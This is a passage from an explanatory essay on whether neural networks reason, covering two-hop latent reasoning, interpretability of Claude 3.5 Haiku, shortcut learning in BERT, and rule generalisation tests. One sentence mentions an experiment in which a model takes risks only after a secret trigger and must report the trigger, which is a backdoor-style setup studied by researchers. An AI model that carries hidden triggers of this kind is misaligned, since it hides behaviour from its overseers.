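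which is closer to the truth unless the truth happens to be 1/n. However, this learner can fit its answer to every question separately, so what it learned about neighbours has no effect on a pair it never saw. A real network uses the same weights for all its answers. The proof therefore cannot exclude chaining within a single pass, and the experiment is the better evidence. There, models that had to answer at once tended to fall back towards the overall frequency of the target, much as the adding unit falls back on 0.20. That is discouraging for an image classifier, which cannot write anything down.

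### Facts joined in training and facts joined in the pass

The steps of out-of-context reasoning appear in neither the input nor the written output. Evans says this reasoning may take place in the forward pass or during training. Even for his question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize, he claims only that the model has "probably" not memorised the answer.

It matters whether the dog classifier combines the facts in the forward pass or during training. If it combines them in the forward pass, it estimates the probability of a collar for each photograph and uses the estimate. But training could combine them if the first set of photographs led the network to represent leashes and collars by almost the same feature, because they appear together. Each training step that raises the "dog" score for a collar would then raise it for a leash too, although no leash is in the picture. Given the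 test photograph, the network would score "dog" directly from the leash, without estimating the probability of a collar.

Both networks would be roughly right about the thick-furred animal, but they would differ on an animal with a slip lead and a visibly bare neck. The network that estimates whether the animal has a collar would detect none and output 0.10, whereas the network that does not distinguish leashes from collars would treat the lead as a collar and output a value closer to 0.60.

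*Connecting the Dots*, the 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues in which models inferred rules and coin biases from scattered documents, is mainly about combining facts during training. In another of its tasks, the documents gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a city with a codename such as "City 12345". One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. Two circles generally cross at two points, and a third distance is needed to choose between them. After training, models could name the real city and answer further questions about it.

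The prompt contains none of the distances, and a forward pass cannot look up old training documents, so the distances must have been combined during training. One can describe this as the model inferring the location from many clues or, equally well, as gradient descent finding the location and the model merely storing it. Even on the second description, the model may still have some reasoning to do, for instance when someone asks which country City 12345 is in.

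### Two hops in one pass

That last question takes two look-ups, or hops, one from the codename to the city and one from the city to the country. Testing whether a model makes both hops in one pass is difficult because ordinary text contains many shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because that country and the actress often appear in the same documents. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

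In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. The training data covered 693 such couples. For 450 of them, it also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to chain the facts. The test used the other 243.

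All four models learned the single facts and answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they couldn't. One possible cause was the order in which the facts were stored. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to retrieve the birthplace. But if the facts were spread at random, about half would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested this anyway by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones. The model still failed. They also gave the model an extra training signal for representing the spouse in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the couples in training but not for new ones.

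When both facts about a couple were in the same training document, the models did answer some questions without written steps. This is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems, because a model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing if the two names keep appearing together, as Balesni and colleagues suggest. The models also had some success when both facts were in the prompt, where they only had to connect the facts, not recall them.

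The strongest positive result comes from mixing invented and real facts. Llama learned, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name the language's creator, which it could know only from its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly in one pass. Since it knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, this is roughly three in ten of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. (One of the fictional people is called Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and Balesni and colleagues give Finland as an example of a country of birth. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess that country from the name. No surname gives away a favourite programming language.)

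Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning". The mixed result supports this, though a skill that works in three cases out of ten is fragile. The researchers cannot explain why models fail to combine two invented facts but can combine an invented fact with a real one.

These results are for models from 2024 and may greatly understate what current models can do. Balesni and colleagues already saw signs that larger models relied less on written steps. In his primer, Evans recommends starting with recent posts by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls "a notable update on past work".

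### Why the second fact fails

Balesni and colleagues suspected that a network uses an entity differently as an answer and as a starting point. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to react to the word "Hay" in its input. The two-hop question, which asks where Russ's spouse was born, doesn't contain that word, so the network would have to react to an answer it has produced only internally. Writing out the intermediate steps removes this problem because "Hay" then becomes part of the input.

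Later experiments with small networks support this. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts, so they knew everything it had seen. Every fact appeared on its own. Some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, which gave the network practice in combining them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the design. Both groups then tested new combinations:

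| First fact | Second fact | New two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | Succeeds, long after the network has memorised its training data |
| Seen only on its own | Practised in combinations | Succeeds, later still |
| Practised in combinations | Seen only on its own | Fails |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Fails |

The long delay in the first row fits an earlier result. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) concluded that transformers learn this skill robustly only if training continues long after they have overfitted their data.

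The position in which the network practised a fact also mattered. Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position in all the training questions but left them in the first. The network then failed whenever a new question needed one of those facts in the second position.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the layers in which the network looks up facts. When the network answered a question about a single fact, it had found the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only had to turn that answer into an output. A simple linear formula almost perfectly reproduced what the upper layers did. In a two-hop question, the network had identified the middle entity by the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which training on that fact alone had not trained them to do.

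If this explanation is right, the failure should disappear when the network can use its lower layers twice. Zhang and colleagues built such a network. Its upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, and the output of one pass becomes the input of a second. It learned to answer all four kinds of question. Training the upper layers separately on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, also helped considerably.

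This suggests that the dog classifier may fail to chain its two facts. It learned that collars go with dogs only from photographs showing collars, so the second link in its chain belongs in the "seen only on its own" column. An ordinary classifier trained on the two sets of photographs might therefore output "collar" for the leash but not "dog". It would then lack inferential promiscuity, an item on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' checklist, because it could use a piece of knowledge in one position but not in another. This forecast is uncertain because the experiments used symbols, and a picture of a leash shares more with a picture of a collar than one arbitrary symbol shares with another.

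When the small networks do succeed, there is good evidence that they use an intermediate conclusion. Ye and colleagues copied the network's internal state for the middle entity from one question into another. Suppose the first question asks for the employer of Ann's mother and the second for the birthplace of Bob's teacher. If the copied state stands for Ann's mother, the network should answer the second question with the birthplace of Ann's mother, which is the right answer to neither question. Copying the state in the middle layers often produced this answer once the network had learned to generalise. While the network was still only memorising, copying almost never did.

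Ye and colleagues also tested a less demanding method, which converts the network's internal state into a word to identify the middle entity. For facts that had appeared in combinations during training, this gave the right entity 92% of the time even in the memorising phase, when the network could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. So finding "collar" inside a classifier would not show that the classifier uses it to reach "dog".

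Longer chains are harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions with two, three and four hops. As the number of hops increased, the training data the models needed grew exponentially and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the need for additional data but did not eliminate it. A single pass can therefore chain a few facts, but not arbitrarily many.

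### Dallas, Texas, Austin

These small networks had far less varied training than commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for chaining inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or memorised a similar sentence.

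A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which approximates the original with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they could trace which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, these led to "Austin". They also found a shortcut that led to "Austin" without going through Texas.

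The original model may not behave like the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model produced the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the features for naming a capital were themselves suppressed, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

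In the most informative experiment, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". The model must have been using the state as an intermediate conclusion and looking up its capital, since a memorised sentence about Dallas cannot explain this answer. The corresponding experiment on the dog classifier would be to switch off its collar feature while leaving the leash in the picture. If the classifier chains as in the formula above, its output should fall from 0.55 to 0.10.

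The swap shows that a route through the state exists and that changing the state can change the answer. It does not show how much of the ordinary answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features drastically, by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength. Swaps with places that were not US states sometimes worked only when they inserted the new features more strongly. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. These results therefore do not establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku usually answered two-hop questions this way.

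Still, the Dallas case is much closer to the pencil-and-paper calculation than anything the adding unit does. People who answer the question also rely on remembered associations, Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, and most of us would say that they worked out the capital if they got there by way of the state. The objection that each of the model's hops is only a learned association would therefore apply to people too. The order of the hops is less certain in general. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that a model computes the first hop in its earlier layers and the second in later ones.

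### What simpler mechanisms can explain

For the results in *Connecting the Dots*, there is a less impressive explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and number tasks with the model Gemma 3 12B. They also used a task in which a model learns always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on, which adds a vector v (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state h:

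new state = h + v

The add-on's v almost always lay along the same line, whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, even though the add-on could have computed a different v for every input. Wang and colleagues then replaced the add-on with a single vector, either extracted from this shared direction or trained from scratch. With either kind of vector, the model could still do much of what had looked like out-of-context reasoning, although the extracted vectors were less reliable.

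For the cities and the number rules, they trained vectors that they added only where the codename appeared. They suggest that the model already represents, say, London, and that training finds a vector that steers the model towards that representation when "City 12345" appears. This supports the doubt Evans's interviewer raised about the number task, that training merely attaches a new name to something already stored.

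The explanation has gaps. If the vector simply turned the codename into London, we would expect it to resemble the difference between the model's states for the two names. It did not, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. Wang and colleagues also tried a task in which the model took risks only after a secret trigger and then had to report having a trigger. Neither the add-on nor a single vector worked well, so we can't tell from this task whether harder cases need more than a vector.

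If the explanation is right, the forward pass treats one name as if it were another, rather than weighing distances to reach a location. Any weighing of distances happened during training, when gradient descent settled on the vector. Someone who counts training as part of a system's reasoning can still say that the system inferred the city, but this case, one of the more striking examples, no longer counts if the reasoning has to occur when the question arrives. The Dallas case is unaffected, since Wang and colleagues studied what a finished model gains from further training, and Claude had no special training for the question about Dallas.

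Huang and colleagues found that a single mechanism produces both sound and false conclusions. They trained five models on facts about invented people who live in Paris and speak French. Given only the fact that Raul also lives in Paris, the models inferred that he speaks French. When the training data instead paired living in Paris with programming in Java, the models tended to infer that Raul programs in Java. As few as four examples of a pairing could be enough to produce these inferences.

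Huang and colleagues call the second conclusion a hallucination, but a person with no other information might make the same guess, because everyone in the training data who lived in Paris and whose programming language was given used Java. The models were better at drawing the first kind of conclusion than the second. Huang and colleagues ranked the possible answers by the probability each model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The expected answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 for true pairings of cities and languages, and between 0.19 and 4.55 for deliberately mismatched ones. Ordering the ten candidates at random would give an average of 4.5, so at least one model had learned practically nothing from the mismatched pairs.

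False conclusions alone do not show that a system fails to reason, since valid reasoning from false premises can also produce them. A reasoner should rely less on a regularity between two things when nothing connects them. The models did this to some extent, but Huang and colleagues attribute it to agreement with what the models had already learned, which need not involve judging causes.

They also found that a transformer with a single layer can learn a symbolic version of the task. Such a network has no second layer to look up the language of Paris after the first has retrieved Raul's home city. Training must therefore have joined the facts, so that learning where Raul lives also changed the language the network outputs for him. They explain this with a mathematical analysis showing that gradient descent favours weights that capture the data with a few shared patterns, and one pattern for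 everybody in Paris is simpler than a separate entry for each person. A version of the network with two of its weight matrices merged into one failed the task.

The same uncertainty about mechanism affects abduction, which is inferring what would explain an observation, such as a dog from a collar. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any examples of how they talk. Pangolin, for example, always answers in German, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The models were then given a conversation in which their own earlier answers showed one of these habits, and had to give their name.

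GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, compared with 49% when it had seen no answers. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for GPT-4o's success with Pangolin. The model may infer the habit of answering in German and then recall which chatbot has it, which would be a chain. Or training may have placed the name and the description so close together inside the model that German text activates both.

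They propose questions that a model could answer only by chaining facts, such as which chatbot would not have written these answers, or whether the model is named after an amphibian. An association between German and "Pangolin" would not help with either question. Their experiments asked only for names and habits, which a model could supply through either chaining or association.

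## Applying one rule to new contents

None of the training photographs in the collar-and-leash example shows a saddle. Suppose someone tells the system that saddles are for horses and then shows it a photograph of a saddle on a fence. A person who knows why collars point to dogs can use this information at once, because one rule covers both cases: an item made for one kind of animal is evidence of that animal.

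The rule names no particular item and no particular animal. Applying it takes variable binding, with the saddle in one role and the horse in the other. Someone who learns what a birdcage is for can put in the birdcage and the bird instead. Systematic generalization is the ability to do this with any contents that fit the roles, including contents that never appeared in training. As a formula, the rule might look like this:

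score for animal k = b + w · Σ_x present(x) · made_for(x, k)

Here present(x) is 1 if item x is in the picture, and made_for(x, k) is 1 if someone has told the system that x is for animals of kind k. The formula is crude because it gives every item the same weight, w, and would count a saddle or a bell even in a picture of a shop. But one sentence about saddles is enough to change its output. The two-cue adder has one weight for collars and one for leashes, and it can't take a sentence as input. Training it on photographs of saddles would add a third weight, and it would need a fourth for birdcages.

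A system that applies the rule also has to match the saddle in the picture with the saddle mentioned in the sentence. It has to do this for items it has not encountered before, so a stored list of matches will not help.

### Networks built to follow rules

Dong and colleagues credit sphere neural networks with syllogistic reasoning. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes another kind of network built to carry out logical inference, the Logical Boltzmann Machine. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that assigns a number, called energy, to every combination of on and off units and tends to settle into combinations with low energy. The paper gives an algorithm that translates any formula of propositional logic into such a network, so that the energy is lowest for the combinations of true and false that satisfy the formula.

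For the formula "if there is a collar, there is a dog", a suitable energy would be

energy = collar · (1 − dog)

The energy is 1 for a collar without a dog and 0 in the other three cases. If one holds "collar" at 1 and the network minimizes its energy, "dog" goes to 1, which is modus ponens. If one holds "dog" at 0, "collar" goes to 0. With few variables, one can calculate the energy of every combination and sort them. With many, the network changes its units at random, favoring lower energy. Tran and colleagues report that, for one class of formulas, the network finds all the solutions after trying a very small percentage of the combinations.

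These machines do not yet apply one rule to new items such as the saddle. Propositional logic treats "there is a saddle" as a unit without parts, so each new item needs its own formula. The translation algorithm also supplies the rule, whereas the dog classifier would have to learn it from examples. Some networks do carry out logical inference, but whether the dog classifier does depends on what it learns in training.

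### A task BERT could have solved

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, compared what one network can compute with what training makes it compute. The network was BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. They trained it to answer logic problems with "true" or "false", so it was a classifier with two labels. A short problem might be:

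- Facts: Alice is calm. Alice is kind.
- Rules: If calm, then proud. If proud and kind, then brave. If lazy, then rude.
- Query: Alice is brave.

The answer is "true", and the proof takes two steps. A query with no proof counts as false. The actual problems used 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules, and proofs of up to six steps. The adjectives are placeholders and the rules change from problem to problem, so a network needs a procedure that works whatever the rules mention, and cannot solve the task by storing facts about calm or brave people.

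Forward chaining is such a procedure. It marks the facts as proved, finds every rule whose conditions are all proved, marks those rules' conclusions as proved, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues showed how to set BERT's weights by hand so that it does this. The first layer arranges the text, each later layer carries out one round, and the last layer also checks the query. A BERT with n layers can therefore solve any of these problems that takes at most n − 2 steps. The hand-built version used a small proportion of the available weights and solved every problem of up to ten steps.

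They then trained an ordinary BERT on randomly generated problems. One way to generate them is to choose facts and rules, then work out the answer. Another is to decide which adjectives are true of Alice, then choose facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but with different frequencies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
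|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Forward chaining would score 100% in every cell. Training BERT on a mixture of both kinds did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% on six-step problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% after a slight change to the answers-first method gave true statements more alternative proofs.

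Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to statistics of the problems that predict the answer. The simplest is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable and never makes fewer provable, so queries in problems with many rules are more often true. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of the queries were true. A network can therefore do well by counting the rules, which forward chaining never does. A regularity like this, which gives right answers on the training distribution without the rule that defines the task, is called a shortcut.

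To check that BERT used this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues balanced the training problems so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. On six-step problems, a BERT trained on the unbalanced set scored 95.5% on that set but 88.3% on the balanced one. Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on the answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing this shortcut helped, though others remained.

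Removing all of these statistical correlations is impractical. If a share p of the queries in a group are true, making half of them true without shrinking the group requires generating about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had true queries, so balancing them requires about five times as many problems. Restricting the group to one average rule length raised the share to 97.5%, which requires 20 times as many, and also restricting it to one number of rules raised the share to 99.1%, which requires 56 times as many. Many other statistics could also be combined.

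Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason. This is hard to dispute for long proofs but may be too sweeping for short ones. The network trained on rules-first problems also correctly answered 99.3% of the two-step answers-first problems. It may have learned to do a few rounds of something like forward chaining and used statistics to guess the answer when a proof was longer. That explanation does not fit the network trained on answers-first problems, which scored only 66.9% on one-step rules-first problems.

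### Why training prefers the shortcut

Later work has both repeated BERT's failure and found ways around it. In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) found the same pattern with BERT and then tried two other designs. One model wrote out a whole proof before answering, but it still used shortcuts. After training on answers-first problems, it scored 93.9% on that kind and 80.6% on rules-first problems. The other model only chose the next rule to apply. An ordinary program applied the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the model. This system scored above 99.8% for every pairing of training and test problems.

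The program applied the rules and tracked what was proved, so the program and the network share the credit. But the network had to choose the next rule, which requires checking the rule's conditions against the facts, whatever they are about. It did this almost without error. In one of its rare mistakes, it wrote "courageous" where the rule used "fearless". Someone who treats the adjectives as placeholders would have no reason to swap them, so what the network had learned about English still affected how it handled the rules.

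Learning one logic task also does not make a network good at others. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) found that a model trained on Zhang and colleagues' problems did no better on other logic datasets.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, explain such failures by the goal of training. Ordinary training tries to make the average error small, while following a rule requires that the largest error be small:

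average error = E_x[error on x]

worst error = sup_x error on x

A network's average error depends on how often each input occurs, so it can be tiny even if the network gets every problem of some rare kind wrong. György and colleagues prove that even a learner that only has to find the right weights for a sum of yes-or-no inputs will pick up shortcuts, unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or supplies an enormous number of examples. They want researchers to aim for correct answers on every input, which they call exact learning. They exempt tasks such as image recognition, where only the data define the right answer. No rule determines for every possible picture whether it shows a dog, so a dog classifier cannot be expected to be exact. But a classifier can be expected to always get from "saddles are for horses" and "this is a saddle" to "this is for horses", because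 that step follows a rule.

A natural reply is that a large, flexible network will find the right rule as long as it is able to represent it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show why this does not follow. They consider an idealised learner that picks the shortest rule that fits its training data. If the rule takes L bits to write down and fits n randomly drawn examples, then with probability 1 − δ,

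error rate on new examples of the same kind ≤ (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule of 100 bits that fits 10,000 examples errs on fewer than 0.8% of new ones, with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds whether or not the shortest rule is the intended one. In one example, the task is to accept strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training data consist of all strings of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits these data perfectly and can be shorter than a rule that compares the two halves, but it rejects 000111.

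Yang and colleagues tested this with small transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. Both models wrote out intermediate steps. One could read everything written so far, and the other, the recursive model, could read only the part it was working on. Yang and colleagues proved that the first kind of model can imitate the second with little overhead, so it was capable of implementing the right rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the length of the working, as a multiple of the longest in training.

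| Length of the working | Reads everything | Reads only the current part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| More than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

Guessing the last digit would succeed about 10% of the time. To find out what the first model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut during training by making a number deep in the working always equal the final answer. When they broke this link, the model with access to everything answered correctly 7.0% of the time and gave the planted number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the number, answered correctly 87.3% of the time.

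Writing out steps did not prevent the model's failure here, just as writing out a whole proof did not help in Enström and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, narrowing what the network had to deal with at each step solved the problem. But this weakens the case for crediting the network with reasoning, because knowing which information bears on a question is a large part of reasoning, and the researchers had built that knowledge in.

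The choice of training problems can help too. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) considers a transformer that must follow a chain of links and is rewarded only for the right final answer. It proves that the transformer learns to move forward along the chain step by step if a fixed share of the training problems are easy. In its experiments, problems of intermediate difficulty were enough.

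### Pictures of sums

*Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* describes networks that labelled pictures of two integers with their sum. It credits them with "autonomous reasoning", partly because of tests on numbers missing from training. The researchers withheld pictures in several ways, and some of the results are stronger evidence than others.

In one experiment, the training set never contained both n + m and m + n, and it left out every n + n. With numbers up to 299, which give 90,000 pictures, the networks labelled almost all the reversed sums correctly. In another, training on a random 15% of the 90,000 pictures was enough for more than 90% accuracy on the rest. With numbers up to 9, the networks failed if even one pair was missing from the training set.

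Interpolation, which means estimating a missing value from known values around it, could explain the successes. Each number up to 299 occurs in 599 pictures, so even a 15% sample contains about 90 pictures of it. Each withheld sum is a gap in an addition table with many filled cells nearby. A network that had learned roughly how large each number is could fill the gap.

The researchers also withheld from training every picture containing a number from 33 to 37 or from 62 to 68. The networks still got most of these sums right. Their training pictures had no 35, for example, but did include numbers with a 3 in the tens place and numbers with a 5 in the ones place. Most of the errors occurred when both numbers were new, and most of these were too low by exactly ten. For 66 + 65, the network gave 121 a probability of 0.55 and the correct answer, 131, a probability of 0.44. Estimating from neighbouring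 sums should produce near misses such as 130 or 132, so a missing ten suggests that the network treated the digits partly separately and lost the carry.

When the researchers withheld all the numbers from 60 to 69, the networks' performance collapsed. The networks had seen a 6 in the ones place and every other digit in the tens place, which would be enough for someone who understands place value. But what they had learned about 6 in the ones place did not help them with 6 in the tens place, so they lacked role-filler independence, an item on the language-of-thought checklist. This is stronger evidence against the claim of autonomous reasoning than the filled gaps are for it.

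A fixed set of labels also limits what a classifier can answer. When all pairs n + n were withheld, the networks got 0 + 0 wrong, because no other pair adds up to 0 and so the label "0" never appeared in training. Similarly, a classifier trained on "dog" and "other" cannot answer "horse", even if it could infer a horse from a saddle.

### Same or different

The classifier has to treat the saddle in the picture and the saddle in the sentence as the same kind of thing, even if saddles are unfamiliar to it. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied a simple version of this judgement, in which a network receives two lists of numbers and classifies them as identical or different. They trained the network on a limited set of lists and tested it on new ones.

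They first built a solution by hand with four hidden units. If s₁ and s₂ are the totals of the two lists, the network computes

f = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ · |s₁ − s₂|

and answers "same" if f is positive. For identical lists, the second term is zero and f is positive. For different lists, a large ρ usually makes f negative. The probability of a correct answer is then (2/π) · arctan(ρ), which is 94% for ρ = 10 and above 99% for ρ = 100. The network can make mistakes, since two different lists may have nearly the same total, but none of its weights refers to any particular list. It has two roles and accepts anything in them.

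Whether training found such a solution depended on richness, Tong and Pehlevan's term for how much a network's internal representations change during training. Researchers can adjust richness through settings such as output scale and learning rate. Networks with rich training learned from few lists, performed well on new ones and did equally well on long and short lists. Networks whose representations hardly changed needed far more lists, up to a number proportional to the square of the list's length. The architecture and the task were the same in both cases, so neither determines whether a network learns the general rule.

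Judging sameness in pictures has been harder. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) cites earlier work in which large, conventionally trained networks could not reliably transfer the judgement to new kinds of shapes. It trained a network of just six layers with a method that looks for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. It held out one kind of shape at a time, and the network reliably handled even the most difficult kinds. Because the method aims at quick learning, some of this success may come from adapting to the new shapes rather than from a rule the network already held.

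Still, these results are better evidence than the sums that one rule is being applied to new contents. The new lists in Tong and Pehlevan's tests do not lie between old ones in an orderly table, and no stored pair of lists can supply the answer. But the rule is very simple and takes a single step.

### Finding the rule in a few examples

Most learners are never told what a saddle is for. They have to work out the rule from a few examples, and any example fits many rules. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this with the word "gavagai", whose meaning a single observation cannot settle. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turns the problem into a test for models that take both pictures and text. A model receives one picture that shows a new concept and a few that do not, and has to sort further pictures.

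Suppose the first picture shows the concept and contains a cat-shaped animal with a woolly texture and stripes. The concept could be any one of these three attributes or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. A second picture, which does not show the concept, contains a woolly, striped, dog-shaped animal. This rules out wool, stripes, and wool with stripes. The four remaining possibilities are the cat shape alone and the cat shape with wool, stripes, or both. If the model is limited to concepts defined by a single attribute, only the cat shape is left.

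The scores average the accuracy on pictures that show the concept and the accuracy on pictures that do not, so guessing gives 0.5. When the instructions stated that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern, Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.904 and GPT-6.1 Terra 0.886. Without this information they scored 0.748 and 0.714. Ogata and colleagues take the difference to show that models have trouble setting up the right range of possibilities. But some of it may be legitimate doubt, because a careful reasoner who does not know that one attribute is enough has good reason to hesitate over a cat-shaped animal without stripes. Networks that only compared how similar the pictures looked scored about 0.61.

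Ogata and colleagues tested separately whether 16 smaller models with publicly available weights could find the rule and whether they could use it. When given the rule, 13 of the models made no mistakes. When given correct descriptions of all the pictures but not the rule, the models scored between 0.460 and 0.959. Most of the models could apply a rule to new contents once they had it, which is what the saddle example requires, but many were poor at working out which rule the examples supported.

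A second set of tests used photographs of 297 species described since 2025. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 0.862, but a network trained on pictures of organisms reached 0.784 by similarity alone, so success with these real species is weaker evidence that a model has found a defining attribute.

### What a passed test can establish

If a system correctly uses saddles, birdcages and a hundred invented items after one sentence about each, it cannot be relying on weights it learned for those items. The evidence for a general rule is stronger when the new items differ more from the old ones and when the test breaks more of the regularities that held in training. BERT solved thousands of new logic problems, but they came from the same generator as the training problems and preserved the link between the number of rules and the answer. The small networks that failed at two-hop questions had been trained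 on every fact, but not in the position the question required.

No finite set of tests can prove that a system holds a rule that covers infinitely many cases. For any such set, some other rule gives the same answers on every test and different answers elsewhere. For example, if no test item weighs more than half a tonne, a system could pass while holding the rule "an item made for one kind of animal is evidence of that animal, unless it weighs more than half a tonne". It would then fail to count a horse trailer as evidence of a horse.

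Testing can put an upper bound on the system's error rate for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. If the true error rate is p, the probability of passing all n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.3% and 1,000 tests, this is just under 5%, so a perfect score makes a higher rate unlikely. But the same score would have given the same bound for a BERT that was counting rules.

Teachers face the same difficulty when they test a pupil's addition with 20 sums. They can usually ignore bizarre alternatives because they know roughly which mistakes children make. People know much less about which rules a network is likely to learn, and a teacher wouldn't think to check for a rule like copying a number from a certain place in the working. Zhang and colleagues could be certain that their hand-built BERT followed forward chaining in every case because they had chosen its weights and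 knew what each layer did.

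## Tests that tell the mechanisms apart

Nobody sets the weights of an ordinary dog classifier by hand, so an experimenter has to infer its mechanism from its answers, training data and internal states. The table lists six photographs and what each mechanism predicts for them, using the made-up percentages from earlier sections. "Rule use" stands for a system that applies one general rule to any item: gear made for an animal is evidence of that animal, unless something else in the picture explains the gear.

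| Photograph | Addition | Combination detection | Chaining | Rule use | What the result separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar only | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Nothing: "dog" fits all |
| Leash only | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Nothing: "dog" fits all |
| Both, attached, on a dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog | Nothing: "dog" fits all |
| Both, attached, on a cat | Dog, unless the cat's features outweigh both cues | Like addition, unless training included cats on leashes | Dog, unless the cat's features outweigh the collar | Not a dog | "Dog" counts against rule use; "not a dog" fits all |
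| Both on a shop shelf | Dog | Not a dog if training included such shelves, otherwise dog | Dog | Not a dog | Rule use from the rest, if training included no shops |
| Leash alone, neck hidden, after the chained training | 0.20, the general share of dogs | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55, by applying two rules in turn | Chaining and rule use from the other two |

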